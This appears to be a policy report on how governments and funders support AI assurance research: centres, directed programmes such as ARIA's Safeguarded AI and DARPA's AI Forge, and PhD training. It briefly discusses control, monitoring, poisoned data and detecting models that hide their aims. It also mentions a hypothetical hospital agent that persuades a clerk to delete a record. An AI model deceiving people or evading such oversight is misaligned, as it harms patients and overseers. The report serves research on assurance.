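The University of York has come closest to founding a centre for assurance. Its Assuring Autonomy International Programme began in 2018 as a £12m partnership with the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a charity that grew out of ship inspection. Its best-known product is AMLAS, a method for building a safety case for a machine-learning component, such as the part of a car that detects pedestrians. Engineers write down what the component must do and in what conditions, show that the training data cover those conditions,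 and then connect each test result to a claim about safety. This works best for a component with one well-defined job, which the hospital's agent does not have. York has since turned the programme into a Centre for Assuring Autonomy, which kept its staff and methods after the original funding ended.

UKRI spread its money more widely. Its Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme, which began in 2020 with £33m, had a hub led from Southampton and six research nodes led by different universities. One node studied verifiability, and others studied subjects such as security, resilience and trust. This reached many more universities than a single centre could. But verification and security researchers in different cities lacked the daily contact of a shared workplace, and the nodes were closer in size to large project grants than to ARPA's laboratories.

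The newest British centres have more money than earlier ones, but their work is less related to assurance. In June 2026 UKRI announced up to £60m over six years for two laboratories. University College London leads SOFAIR, which will design new kinds of open-source AI that run on ordinary hardware. Oxford leads BOLD, whose three themes are new ways to train AI, systems that learn alongside people, and robots that learn from limited data (University of Oxford's *Oxford to host new UK AI Research Lab*).

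None of those three themes is assurance. BOLD intends its systems to operate safely, and it will publish its models and test data, which outsiders could examine. SOFAIR's work is a little closer to assurance, because the University of Oxford says the laboratory wants to address weak reasoning, poor awareness of uncertainty and a lack of explainability in current systems. A model with accurate uncertainty estimates would help a hospital decide which merged files a person should check. But both laboratories exist to build better AI, so a government should not count the £60m as spending on verification.

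Their funding is also less secure than ARPA's was. UKRI is giving each laboratory about £8m at first and will release the rest after an assessment in autumn 2026, only months after the announcement. UKRI does not appear to have published the result by early December. The original call, UKRI's *Fundamental AI Research Lab*, offered an 18-month research grant from May 2026 and a separate six-year training grant. A doctoral student who started that October would keep a stipend, but the team around the student could lose its funding after one year. An early assessment protects taxpayers from a bad choice, but it can also make it harder to recruit the experienced engineers who are a large part of the reason for having a centre.

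### LawZero

In September 2026 Canada and Germany promised up to C$300m to an organisation outside the universities, Yoshua Bengio's non-profit LawZero (2026), which also holds one of the Alignment Project's grants. Even after inflation, the full amount is more than ARPA gave all twelve universities in 1969, although LawZero will presumably spend it over several years. It is also six times the original budget of the Canadian AI Safety Institute. LawZero had reportedly already raised about US$30m from donors, as well as a grant from the Gates Foundation (The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand*).

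LawZero will use the money to hire researchers, open an office in Berlin and set up its own computing infrastructure in Canada, all in support of Scientist AI. Scientist AI is supposed to explain the world without having goals of its own, and LawZero expects it could act as a guardrail for other companies' models. At the hospital, it might estimate the chance that an agent's next command would destroy a record and block the command if that chance was too high.

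An independent organisation can pursue an idea like this much faster than a university. It can pay engineers more, has no departments to negotiate with, and does not require its staff to teach. Universities could hardly run a project like this, which needs a large team to build one system.

The objection to the National Materials Laboratory also applies to LawZero. It grew out of Mila, Quebec's AI institute, and BetaKit reports that many of its researchers have connections there. The non-profit can host students but doesn't award degrees, so some of the money will move existing specialists from one employer to another. C$300m is also a lot to commit to one approach when nobody knows which will work. And if LawZero succeeds, it will have built a powerful AI system that someone else has to check. Canada and Germany would be wise to spend a small part of the sum, perhaps a tenth, on university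 teams whose job is to find out how Scientist AI fails.

### When to found a centre, and how to close one

A centre makes more sense than a funding call once several groups need the same expensive resource, such as a simulated hospital, a laboratory for attacking tamper-proof sensors, or a shared collection of formal specifications. The host university must already be strong in each of the separate disciplines. ARPA refused to fund universities that weren't, and Sproull warns that interdisciplinary programmes built on weak disciplines are dangerous. The easiest way to find suitable universities is to run a call first and see where several winners want to work together.

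A new centre could be about the size of one of the materials laboratories. In 1985 the average laboratory received about $2m a year, or about $6m in today's money, and had 30 faculty members, 25 graduate students, six postdocs and six technicians. NSF spent 60% of its money for the laboratories on group research, 30% on shared facilities and 10% on trying out new ideas. BOLD and SOFAIR could each receive about £5m a year, which is close to the average laboratory's budget in today's money. The Alignment Project's £27m funded 60 projects, but could instead have paid for one such centre for five or six years. A country with only that much to spend should probably keep to projects, while one with £20m a year could afford two centres and still run a good call for project proposals.

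Funders tend to forget the cost of closing a centre when they open it. Suppose a centre takes six doctoral students a year, each for four years, at £50,000 a year per student. If the funder closes it without notice just after a new group arrives, the 24 students need a total of 60 more years of support, which costs £3m. With three years' notice, only the newest six lack funding, for one year each, and the cost falls to £300,000. Staff are harder to replace than this funding. The engineers who maintain the simulated hospital will start to leave as soon as they hear of the closure, and without them the hospital will stop working long before the last student graduates.

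A funder still has to be willing to close centres. Between 1972 and 1985 NSF phased out seven materials laboratories and started five new ones. It gave smaller grants to several of the universities that were losing a laboratory, including Purdue and Case Western Reserve, so that the best research group at each could carry on.

The centres that most need closing may not look like failures, because their members keep publishing. In one common case, the professors treat the block grant as an entitlement, divide it equally and go back to their own departments. A funder can detect this by counting the projects that need the shared equipment or a colleague from another subject. In another case, a centre for assurance drifts into being an ordinary AI laboratory. This can happen within a few years without anyone deciding that it should, because work that makes AI more capable attracts more citations,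 company partners and better job offers than work that checks it. The funder can make work on assurance a condition of renewal, as NSF did with joint work, and ask at every review which claims about a real AI system the centre has confirmed or refuted since the last review.

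## Running a directed programme with fixed technical goals

A funder that pays for a centre gives up most of its control over the research, whereas in a *directed programme* a single programme director keeps it. The director chooses a technical goal, signs contracts with teams that might reach it, and can change or end any contract along the way. DARPA is the best-known agency that works like this, although it also founded the materials laboratories with block grants. Britain set up the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) on similar lines. Both agencies now run programmes on AI assurance, and ARIA has already rebuilt its own around a different goal.

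### How a director steers

Directors begin with a thesis, which combines a claim that teams can do something most experts consider impossible or impractical with a way to demonstrate it. ARIA publishes its theses, so outsiders can see how one leads to contracts. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) organised his thesis around three doubts held by sceptics: that anybody could write down precisely what safety means in the real world, that an AI system trained to meet such a specification would be competitive, and that anyone would use it. He created a technical area for each doubt, with a demonstration intended to refute it.

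The director then writes a call for each area, picks teams and sets dated milestones. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), a call for the machine-learning area, describes milestones that depend closely on one another. The theorists would hand over a full description of their mathematical language in September 2026 so that the programmers could build it, and the application teams would deliver products or working pilots by the end of 2027. If the theorists were late, they would delay everyone else, which rarely happens with separate project grants.

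The right to stop is worth a lot if early results are informative. Suppose a project costs £10m, has a 20% chance of working and would be worth £40m if it did. On average it loses £2m. Now suppose the director can first spend £1m of the budget on a trial that looks promising for 80% of the projects that would work and 25% of those that would not. The trial will look promising 36% of the time (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.25). If the director continues only in those cases, the expected gain is

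0.16 × £40m − £1m − 0.36 × £9m = £2.16m.

The same idea is now worth funding. But if half of the good projects and half of the bad ones looked promising in the trial, the programme would lose £1.5m on average. A director can find out within a year or two whether a drone resists hackers. It's much harder to find out whether an interpretability method would expose a model that hides its aims, because nobody has a confirmed example to test it on.

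Economists have reached similar conclusions about the "ARPA model". Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues (2019), in *Funding Breakthrough Research*, argue that it suits agencies with a clear mission, working on technologies that are young enough to improve quickly and in which good ideas struggle to find funding. AI assurance is young and parts of it lack funding, but its mission is clear only where people agree on what success would look like.

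Evidence that the model beats ordinary grants is thin, and much of it comes from ARPA-E, an American energy agency modelled on DARPA. In *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, Goldstein and Kearney (2017) found that its directors favoured proposals that divided the reviewers, which a panel that averages scores would tend to reject. Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues (2020) compared 25 start-ups that ARPA-E funded in 2010 with similar firms. The funded start-ups patented more than the others. They also did better in business than firms ARPA-E had turned down, but no better than other clean-energy start-ups. DARPA's own record is even harder to judge because its successes, such as the internet, are better remembered than its failures.

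### HACMS

The closest precedent for AI assurance is DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which ran from 2012 to 2017. Its first director was Kathleen Fisher, a computer scientist from Tufts University who now runs ARIA. She wanted vehicle software that attackers could not take over. Some teams built verified operating systems, others wrote control software, and others combined these on real vehicles. A separate team attacked the results.

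The attackers easily took control of an ordinary small quadcopter. Eighteen months later they tried again on a version with the new software. They had six weeks and full access to the source code, but could not break in.

DARPA then moved on to larger vehicles. Klein and colleagues (2018) describe the final test in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*. In February 2017 a Boeing helicopter flew itself around the hills near Mesa, Arizona, with a safety pilot on board, while malicious software attacked it from its camera system and an infected USB stick. The attack compromised some subsystems but did not affect flight safety.

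The teams had verified only some of the helicopter's software. They used the verified seL4 kernel to keep its parts separate, so an attacker who controlled the camera could not send commands to the flight controls. HACMS is therefore a better precedent for containing an AI system than for verifying one. The hospital could treat its agent as the teams treated the camera, and assume it might do anything within its own compartment. That would stop the agent from reaching the database directly, but it could still persuade a clerk to delete a record.

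HACMS suited a directed programme unusually well. Researchers in Sydney had already finished the first seL4 proof in 2009, Boeing had a helicopter to put it in, and generals could understand a failed attack. The programme left universities, including groups at Yale and Minnesota, with open-source tools and people who knew how to use them, but not with steady funding. In 2021 Australia's national science agency stopped supporting the Sydney group that had written seL4, and the University of New South Wales had to take it in. A director who wants a field to last beyond the contracts has to fund that separately, because a programme can meet its technical goals without anyone creating a permanent academic post.

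Around 2018, DARPA extended the work to machine learning with a programme called Assured Autonomy. Its director, Sandeep Neema, appears in ARLIS's *Should You Rely on That AI?* (2021) as both a DARPA programme manager and a professor at Vanderbilt University. Proofs before deployment could not cover every input a neural network might receive, so several teams built monitors to detect unfamiliar inputs and hand control to a simpler system. One test case was a Boeing network that used a camera to keep a taxiing aircraft near the centre of the runway. DARPA has since started CLARA, which combines machine learning with automated reasoning whose steps people can check, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program*.

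### The gatekeeper

ARIA's £59m Safeguarded AI programme started with a more ambitious goal than any of these. Its first director, David Dalrymple, wanted to show that people could use very powerful AI safely without trusting it. He thought that tests gave too little assurance, and wanted a guarantee that

P(the system causes something unsafe, starting from C) ≤ p, for every C in I,

where I is an infinite set of plausible starting conditions. This is the guaranteed safe AI approach with a particular design, which Dalrymple called a "gatekeeper".

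If a gatekeeper were used on a power grid, AI models would first help engineers write a mathematical model of the grid and a specification of what counts as safe, and people would audit both. Another AI model would then train a controller and search for a proof that it meets the specification. A small, verified program would check the proof, and the controller would go into use only if the proof passed. Under one of Dalrymple's sample specifications, there must be less than a one in 10,000 chance that anyone suffers harm they would have avoided if the controller had done nothing.

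A proof like this needs a *certificate*, a mathematical object that is hard to find but easy to check. Suppose the grid has k units of power in reserve. Every minute it gains a unit with probability 0.6 or loses one with probability 0.4, and the lights go out if k reaches zero. Take the function V(k) = (2/3)^k. It equals 1 when the lights go out, and on average it does not rise from one minute to the next:

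0.6 × (2/3)^(k+1) + 0.4 × (2/3)^(k−1) = (2/3)^k.

A standard theorem in probability then implies that the chance of the lights ever going out is at most the value of V at the start. With 23 units in reserve, that value is about 0.00009, just under the limit of one in 10,000. Anyone can check the equation in a minute, but finding a similar function for a real grid controlled by a neural network is much harder, which is why Dalrymple wanted AI to search for one.

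Mirco Giacobbe's team at Birmingham works on certificates of this kind. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists many other small theory teams, most of them at universities, including Oxford, York, Bristol, Edinburgh and University College London. Several of the projects have already closed. Other teams studied possible uses. The start-up HASH, for example, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how drugs get from factories to patients.

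Dalrymple also had a political aim. He estimated that people expected the safe route to take 30 years and deliver only 3% of the economic value of unrestrained AI, so nobody would agree to wait for it. He argued that if a demonstration convinced them the safe route would take less than 15 years and deliver more than 5%, the main players would each have good reason to take it as long as the others did. *Davidad's Provably Safe AI Architecture*, an essay that uses Dalrymple's nickname, treats this change in incentives as a key reason to back a programme so unlikely to succeed.

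### The change of direction

ARIA planned to spend £18m, nearly a third of the budget, on the machine-learning area through a single award to a non-profit organisation. It first offered up to five small teams a total of £1m to spend three and a half months writing full proposals, and warned that it might fund none of the proposals. Applicants had to show how they would keep dangerous capabilities secure, and predict how much of their progress would come from their own work and how much from general improvements in AI.

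By autumn 2025 Dalrymple expected general AI progress to supply many of the capabilities he had planned to fund. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he told a colleague and ARIA's chief technology officer that he would probably pick no winner in the competition. The technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple, who had not considered that he could stop a competition so close to its deadline, quickly agreed, as did the chief executive.

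Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, later took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser. In *Safeguarded AI*, a new thesis from May 2026, Ammann gives two reasons for changing the programme. Frontier AI had advanced faster than expected, so ARIA moved the £18m to tools that any AI model could use. An international consensus on gatekeepers had also become less likely to arrive in time, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient.

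ARIA also cancelled the next stage of funding for power grids, supply chains and other physical systems, though existing projects could finish. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, the original plan assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. That assumption had proved false, so ARIA prioritised cybersecurity.

| | 2024 thesis | 2026 thesis |
|---|---|---|
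| Main thing to verify | AI controllers for physical systems | Security-critical software, with physical systems later |
| Machine learning | £18m for one non-profit | Cancelled, with the money moved to tools |
| Hoped-for wider effect | International agreement to use powerful AI only behind a gatekeeper | Infrastructure that withstands AI-assisted attacks |

The tools are the most original part of the new thesis. Today's proof software suits human users, who keep their work in text files. Ammann wants a shared database that lets thousands of AI agents work in parallel and accepts a theorem only with a valid proof. She compares this to the relational model of 1970, the theory behind most modern databases. Other teams are working on ways for people to audit the specifications, because correct proofs would not reveal an error in them.

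In May 2026 ARIA offered another £20m for cybersecurity. Under its call, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), three to six "blue teams" will each receive about £2.5m to £3.5m to build verified software, and one "red team" will attack it. In each eight-week cycle, the blue teams will build for six weeks, the red team will attack for one, and the blue teams will spend the last week studying the red team's report and choosing a harder target with ARIA. A blue team that starts on time could complete eight cycles before the funding ends in November 2027. ARIA expects each blue team to have two to four people and to spend up to £200,000 per cycle on computing, so eight cycles of computing could use about half of a £3m award.

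The first teams were due to start in September 2026. By early December, ARIA had not named them and was accepting further applications every quarter. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027, so a team that joins in spring 2027 would have only a few cycles.

### Good steering, or a lost goal?

Dalrymple was right to stop the £18m award. About a year later, Claude wrote its proofs for 123 open-source libraries. The cybersecurity call cites an earlier test in which ordinary models turned specifications into verified programs for 82% of tasks in one programming language, though only 27% in another. A new non-profit would have spent much of its first year hiring while the companies overtook it. ARIA had put at most £1m into the competition for the award, and directed programmes are supposed to let a director stop even his favourite project at that cost.

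The case against the change is that ARIA's new programme doesn't address the original question of whether people could rely on an AI system's behaviour. Verified software is useful to a hospital under attack from hackers, but it doesn't show what the hospital's own agent will do when told to tidy up the patient files. The new programme also depends on somebody else answering that question. Ammann lists among her open questions whether frontier models will stay "reasonably steerable through 2030", because that affects how much they can contribute to her tools.

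Companies are also much keener to fund proofs about software than proofs about AI controllers. ARIA's work on modelling languages and auditing specifications is still hard to find elsewhere, and the theory teams continue to study neural controllers. But without an application for testing the teams' certificates, it will be difficult to tell whether they work on anything larger than an example.

Ammann's defenders can reply that attacks on real infrastructure are already happening, that cybersecurity produces results faster, and that a programme with 18 months left should not start on a power grid. These are good reasons to put most of the applications money into cybersecurity, but weaker reasons to cancel the whole stage for physical systems. The open release of dangerous models makes secure software more urgent, but it does not make a neural network that controls a grid any safer. ARIA could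 have kept one team testing the original idea on a small physical system for about the price of one blue team.

Future directors could reduce the risk of losing a goal in this way by stating it separately from the method in the programme's thesis. For example, showing that a neural controller can run part of a grid with a proven limit on blackouts is a goal, while training special AI models to find the proof is a method. AI progress is a good reason to drop the method, but a director who wants to drop the goal should have to explain who else will pursue it.

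### AI Forge

The largest directed effort at American universities came out of the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan is mostly about building AI faster, but it acknowledges that developers poorly understand how frontier models work, which makes the models hard to use in defence. It told DARPA to lead a programme, with NSF and US CAISI, on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness. It also called for the next national AI research plan to prioritise those subjects, and for a hackathon in which academics would look for weaknesses in AI systems.

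DARPA named its programme AI Forge. In January 2026 it brought together eight frontier AI companies, chief AI officers from more than 15 military and intelligence agencies, and other officials to agree on the questions. DARPA's *AI Forge* sets out the result, 15 challenges in three areas:

- *Interpretability* covers finding what caused a model's decision, tracing failures that develop over many steps, and explaining the plans of AI agents. It also includes checking scientific results from AI systems that know more than their human reviewers.
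- *Control* covers keeping AI systems within the limits their operators set, and predicting from tests how they will behave in use.
- *Adversarial robustness* covers resistance to deliberate attack, including attacks through poisoned training data or through other AI systems.

Much of this would be useful outside the military. One challenge is to develop tests that a model cannot recognise as tests, and ways to estimate the risk of rare but catastrophic failures, both of which a hospital also needs.

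DARPA revises its list of challenges every six months. The second version, in GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, has nine challenges instead of 15 and adds a fourth area, AI assurance, which includes keeping the evidence for a system valid as conditions change. Frequent revisions help DARPA respond quickly to a fast-moving field, but it could drop a question while a university is still assembling a team to work on it.

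In June 2026 DARPA asked universities what they could contribute. Its request, *AI Forge Program* (2026), described year-long projects of $750,000 to $3m or more and allowed one response per university. DARPA received nearly 130 responses. A non-profit, Riverside Research, then invited short proposals on the programme's behalf. A council chooses some of the teams to present their ideas at a "Pitch Day" and then picks the winners.

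The funding turned out to be smaller than the request suggested. *About AI Forge*, a page by GovSignals, the company that runs the programme's website, put the first-round limit at $1.5m, including overheads but not computing. NSF had promised to combine academic talent with "frontier-scale compute, models and expertise". In the first round, this means cloud computing and model credits. These have no fixed ceiling per project, but each team has to estimate what it needs and justify the figure.

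The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, put AI Forge at $40m in a statement reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*. That would pay for 26 projects at the $1.5m limit. In August the programme's website listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects. The first round has since closed, but neither DARPA nor Riverside Research appears to have announced any winners by early December.

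Universities may also submit only one proposal per round, on one challenge. This stops a few famous laboratories from flooding the competition and lets the University of Memphis submit as many proposals as MIT. But a university with ten good groups must first choose among them, and its vice-president for research may well pick the professor with the most defence contracts over a newcomer with a better idea. If all 129 institutions applied and six won, the official success rate would be under 5%, and it would be lower still if it included the groups that their own universities had turned down.

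The projects are also expensive for their length. A one-year, $1.5m project spends about five times as much per year as an average grant under NSF's earlier safety programme. Few universities can recruit a team quickly enough for a one-year project, so most of the money will probably go to people they already employ.

### What the national-security mission costs

Working on national security gives AI Forge industry participation and a customer who needs reliable systems, both of which a civilian programme would struggle to get. Eight competing companies came to the workshop, and generals need evidence that a system works before they trust soldiers' lives to it. *Launching University RFI and Critical AI Challenges Report*, a post by supporters of the programme, calls it a crucial step towards getting alignment research into government and military systems. A funder with a customer can also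 judge more easily whether a result is useful, which is one of the conditions that made HACMS work.

However, the mission limits which questions researchers are asked to study. One challenge concerns AI systems that keep learning during operations, which an enemy could corrupt by feeding them false data. DARPA's report says the benefits of such systems outweigh the risks, and calls for research to make them secure. A civilian regulator would first ask whether anyone should deploy them at all. The published lists of people who set the agenda mention companies and officials but no academics, so the people most likely to question deployment had little chance to do so.

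It also limits who can do the work. Only American citizens and permanent residents can lead or co-lead a project. Other foreigners can take part, even as technical leads, but each must be separately justified and approved before Pitch Day, and permanent residents have to fill in the same forms. More than half of computer science doctorates from American universities go to students on temporary visas. Some of the best young researchers will therefore be unable to lead projects, and others may choose a subject with less paperwork. Foreign universities cannot apply, whereas Britain's Alignment Project took applications from 42 countries.

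These restrictions matter less because the results are supposed to be public. The projects count as fundamental research, and DARPA wants teams to release their work under permissive open-source licences. A British hospital or a Canadian regulator could use an American method for detecting poisoned data without paying for it. The deal DARPA offers the companies includes the same free use and a chance to "help shape the verification infrastructure" for future models. This is a reasonable way to get a tool adopted, but it does little to establish whether a company's own system is safe.

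NSF already helps run AI Forge, so it is well placed to make up for most of this. When the best teams finish their year, it could offer them longer grants that are open to students of any nationality and let them apply the same methods to hospitals or courts. Even $10m a year would pay for 30 such grants at the rate of NSF's earlier safety programme, and would give people a reason to stay in the subject after DARPA moves on to its next list of challenges.

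## Training researchers and keeping them in universities

Training a new researcher takes much longer than most project grants last. A British student who starts a PhD in October 2027 should finish in 2031. After a three-year postdoc, she might become a lecturer in 2034, take on her first student in 2035 and see that student graduate in 2039. Public money can help at each of these stages, as people can leave at any of them, mostly for companies.

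### Doctoral training centres

Britain pays for many AI PhDs through *centres for doctoral training*. Each centre admits a group of students every year, teaches them together and finds them supervisors. Two of these centres have specialised in safe AI.

King's College London and Imperial College London opened the Safe and Trusted AI centre (STAI CDT) in 2019. STAI CDT's *UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI Welcomes its fifth cohort* (2023) reports an intake of 20, up from 11 in 2020. According to STAI CDT's *PhD programme*, the focus is *symbolic AI*, in which a system reasons with explicit statements and rules that people can read and check. This was a sensible choice for assurance in 2019. But a centre that admits five yearly groups to a four-year PhD commits itself to a theme for eight years, and large language models soon became more important than symbolic AI. The students adapted, and one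 studied how much the code ChatGPT writes varies between identical requests.

STAI CDT's *Theses* lists graduates' work on a wide range of subjects. Patrick Henriksen, the first to finish, wrote about verifying and repairing neural networks, which is clearly assurance. Others wrote about the transparency of social media algorithms and the explanations people want from robots. A funder that only counts PhDs in safe AI will include all of these, whether or not they are about assurance.

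York's centre, SAINTS, admitted its first students in September 2024. It aims to take about 12 a year and 60 in total, according to University of York's *SAINTS CDT*. They come from law, philosophy, sociology and health sciences as well as computer science, engineering and mathematics, and those who cannot program attend a boot camp before term. Students choose a research project only after they are admitted, and spend much of the first six months on taught courses and teamwork.

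The University of York's *Doctoral Training Centre for next generation of AI experts established at York* (2023) reports that UKRI divided £117m among 12 centres in 2023. That averages £9.75m per centre. If York received an average share, each of its 60 students costs UKRI about £160,000. The full cost is higher because UKRI does not pay for buildings, overheads or professors' supervision time.

King's College London also entered that competition, and UKRI's *Summary of Successful Outline Proposals* (2023) lists the college's bid for a new centre called STaR-AI. King's now runs a doctoral programme of that name itself, which suggests that the bid failed at the final stage. UKRI let existing centres reapply but gave reviewers no information about them. This was fair to newcomers, but reviewers had only the applicant's own account of how well a centre had taught the subject.

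Neither centre appears to have published figures on where its graduates work, and York's first students will not finish until 2028. STAI CDT does report that one student, Richard Willis, moved to a postdoc on an AISI-funded project about cooperation between AI systems. The nearest comparison with published figures is Edinburgh's centre for biomedical AI. According to AI4BI CDT's *Alumni Destinations*, 42% of its graduates worked in industry in autumn 2025, 42% in academia, 11% in research organisations and 5% in healthcare. These percentages would fit a group of 19 people, so they are a rough guide at best.

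### Fellowships and short programmes

Fellowships fund individual students rather than centres. The Future of Life Institute offers PhD fellowships named after Vitalik Buterin, the cryptocurrency founder whose donation pays for them. They cover fees for up to five years and have paid students at British, American and Canadian universities $40,000 a year (roughly £30,000) for living costs. By comparison, a UKRI-funded student at York received £20,780 in 2025, according to the university's *UKRI funded PhD in Safe Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025). The institute also funds postdocs at $80,000 a year.

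Fellows can work on a subject their professor has no grant for. But a fellow may be the only person in the department who works on AI safety, while a student at York has eleven classmates.

Short mentored programmes mostly operate outside universities. In the best known, MATS, participants spend about three months on a project with an experienced safety researcher, often one who works for a company or a non-profit. MATS says that about 80% of its alumni work on AI safety. It is hard to tell how much of this is due to the programme, because it is selective and many participants would probably have entered the field anyway. But a physicist or a programmer can find out in three months whether they are good at the work. A public funder could pay universities to run similar programmes every summer and offer PhD places to the best participants.

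### The American test of a shorter PhD

The US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission fellowships will train about 100 students in both AI and another scientific subject. The department aims to cut the PhD from six or seven years to four, according to UA.News' *US Department of Energy announces 12 AI grants worth $159 million*. Each student will also do research at a national laboratory and at a company.

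The DOE Office of Science's call, *Genesis Mission Graduate Fellowship Pilot* (2026), offers five awards of $20m, or about $1m per student. Only $20m is planned for the first year. The rest depends on Congress, according to the US Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Graduate Fellowship to Advance American Scientific Leadership* (2026). A British centre's grant, by contrast, runs for 102 months, long enough for five groups of students to finish.

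| Scheme | Length | Intake | Cost to the funder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and Trusted AI (King's and Imperial) | 4 years | 20 in 2023 | – |
| SAINTS (York) | 4 years | about 12 a year | about £160,000 per student |
| Vitalik Buterin PhD fellowships | up to 5 years | a handful a year | $40,000 a year, plus fees and expenses |
| MATS | about 3 months | dozens per round | – |
| Genesis Mission fellowships | 4 years | about 100 in all | up to $1m per student |

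The fellowships are for applying AI to science, but assurance programmes could copy the shorter degree. If a professor can supervise four students at a time, one graduates about every 20 months when each takes six and a half years, compared with every 12 months when each takes four. The shorter degree would therefore produce over 60% more graduates with the same number of supervisors. British universities already offer shorter degrees.

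UA.News reports that universities will be responsible for students who overrun, though the students won't lose support. This gives universities a reason to choose topics that students can finish on time. A student who extends a known verification method can plan to finish in four years, whereas one who looks for hidden objectives in a language model may find nothing for three. The department has at least recognised the problem, since the agenda in DOE Office of Science's *Genesis Mission Graduate Fellowship Pilot Program Virtual Town Hall Registration* included how to handle students who need longer. The first fellows will not finish until about 2031, so anyone designing an assurance programme now won't have the pilot's results.

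The fellowships are also restricted to domestic students, although more than half of the country's computer science doctorates go to people on temporary visas. York accepts foreign students, but UKRI's funding rules limit how many, and UKRI grants cover no more than the fee a British student would pay. A PhD on AI and law that York advertised in 2025 was open only to applicants who qualified for home fees. Foreign students who need a visa must study full-time, and some need security clearance. For a subject with so few good applicants, paying the higher overseas fee for several students a year would be a cheap improvement.

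### The pull of industry

In 2011, about 41% of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went to companies and about the same share went to universities. By 2022, 71% went to companies and 20% to universities, according to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2024*. If York's graduates followed the 2022 pattern, UKRI would spend about £800,000 for each one who stayed in academia. If 42% stayed, as at the biomedical centre, it would spend about £390,000.

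UKRI asked its centres to prepare students for "a diversity of career paths" as well as university posts, and many of the York centre's partners expect to offer jobs to its graduates. A government that wants researchers to stay in universities also has to pay for their work there after the PhD.

Companies can offer much more money. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100m, as much as the Department of Energy plans to spend on all its fellows. Hardly anyone in assurance will get an offer like that, but a much smaller one could tempt a student on £20,780 a year.

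Universities also lose AI professors to industry, which harms their students. In *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (2024), Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin studied AI professors who left North American universities for industry between 2004 and 2018. Students at the affected universities later founded fewer AI start-ups and raised less money for them. The effect was significant for departures of tenured professors and of deep learning specialists. They think the most likely explanation is that the students learned less about AI. The study counts start-ups, not research papers, but the same loss of teaching would presumably harm future researchers.

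New professors in America also find it harder to get funding. Allen and Taufer (2026) report in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* that the success rate for NSF grants fell from 26% to 19% in the 2025 financial year, so a professor must now write more than five proposals on average to win one grant, up from about four. NSF's scheme for early-career computer scientists, which had helped people outside the big research universities, is now inactive. Research spending at the best-funded computing departments rose from $28.5m to $45.5m in a year but barely changed at the poorest. A new professor at a small university has several reasons besides salary to take a company's offer.

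### Is a departure a loss?

Some people in the field think these moves put assurance skills where they are most useful. A researcher who joins a developer's safety team can test models before release, see the training data and fix the problems she finds. If the hospital's agent tends to merge the wrong files, someone at the company that built it can correct it much more easily than a lecturer who reads about it later. On this view, a PhD programme has succeeded if all its graduates join Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

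Others think the public loses independent experts when researchers move to AI companies. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) quotes a policy manager at a non-profit who said that people assume "the AI labs have the best scientists" and so trust what the companies report about their own models. Every researcher who moves to a company makes that assumption more accurate and leaves fewer people outside the companies to check those reports.

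Both views are right about individual graduates, and a funder can reasonably accept that many will leave. Losing a supervisor is far more serious. A professor with four students at a time produces about one graduate a year. If that professor leaves ten years early, the university trains about ten fewer graduates and the current four students need a new supervisor, while the company that hires the professor gains only one employee. Money for retention should therefore go mainly to people who teach.

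### Too few supervisors

Extra PhD places achieve little if nobody can supervise the students. UKRI has found from earlier centres that each needs 20 to 40 supervisors. When SAINTS is full, it will have about 48 students, or between one and two and a half per supervisor. Ten centres of that size would need 200 to 400 supervisors, but a worldwide count found only about 600 technical AI safety researchers, many of them at companies.

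The centres will not soon fill this gap themselves. If 20% of York's 60 graduates stayed in academia and half of those eventually supervised students, only six would become supervisors. At the biomedical centre's rate, about 13 would. The first would probably not be appointed before 2031.

A government with £10m to spend should therefore hire faculty before it pays for many new student places. Suppose ten professors in the country can supervise assurance research and each already has four students. At £200,000 per place, £10m would pay for 50 more students, and each professor would have nine. Some professors manage that many, but usually with the help of senior postdocs, whom a young field lacks. The government could instead spend £5m on five new faculty posts, at £200,000 a year each for five years, and £5m on 25 students. The country would then have 65 students and 15 supervisors, or just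 over four students per supervisor.

Not every supervisor has to be a specialist in AI safety. A York student who studies liability for AI accidents needs a lawyer for most of the PhD and an AI expert for part of it. If every student had one AI specialist and one supervisor from another field, six AI specialists could supervise all 48 students at SAINTS, with eight each, because the other supervisors would do much of the routine work. The lawyer would also learn about AI, and may later need less help to supervise such a student. Co-supervision of this kind won't work for a thesis on the internals of language models, where both supervisors would need to know the subject.

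### Research that needs human participants

A supervisor's own training also limits what students can study. Only an experiment with human participants can show how often the hospital's agent could persuade a clerk to delete a record, and few computer scientists know how to run that kind of experiment.

Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them about such work. Respondents rated barriers from 0 (no effect) to 4 (a large effect). Lack of time scored highest at 2.6, followed by lack of funding at 2.3 and lack of participants at 1.8. One interviewee lost a grant and had to abandon a study that would have cost $300,000. Another estimated that a purely computational paper costs less than $1,000.

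Several junior researchers also said that supervisors or institutions had discouraged them. One PhD student planned to fit the work they cared about into a thesis that would still look like ordinary AI research. A woman in a theoretical group avoided human studies because she feared colleagues would dismiss them as "woman" research. Technical researchers collaborated across disciplines less than the others.

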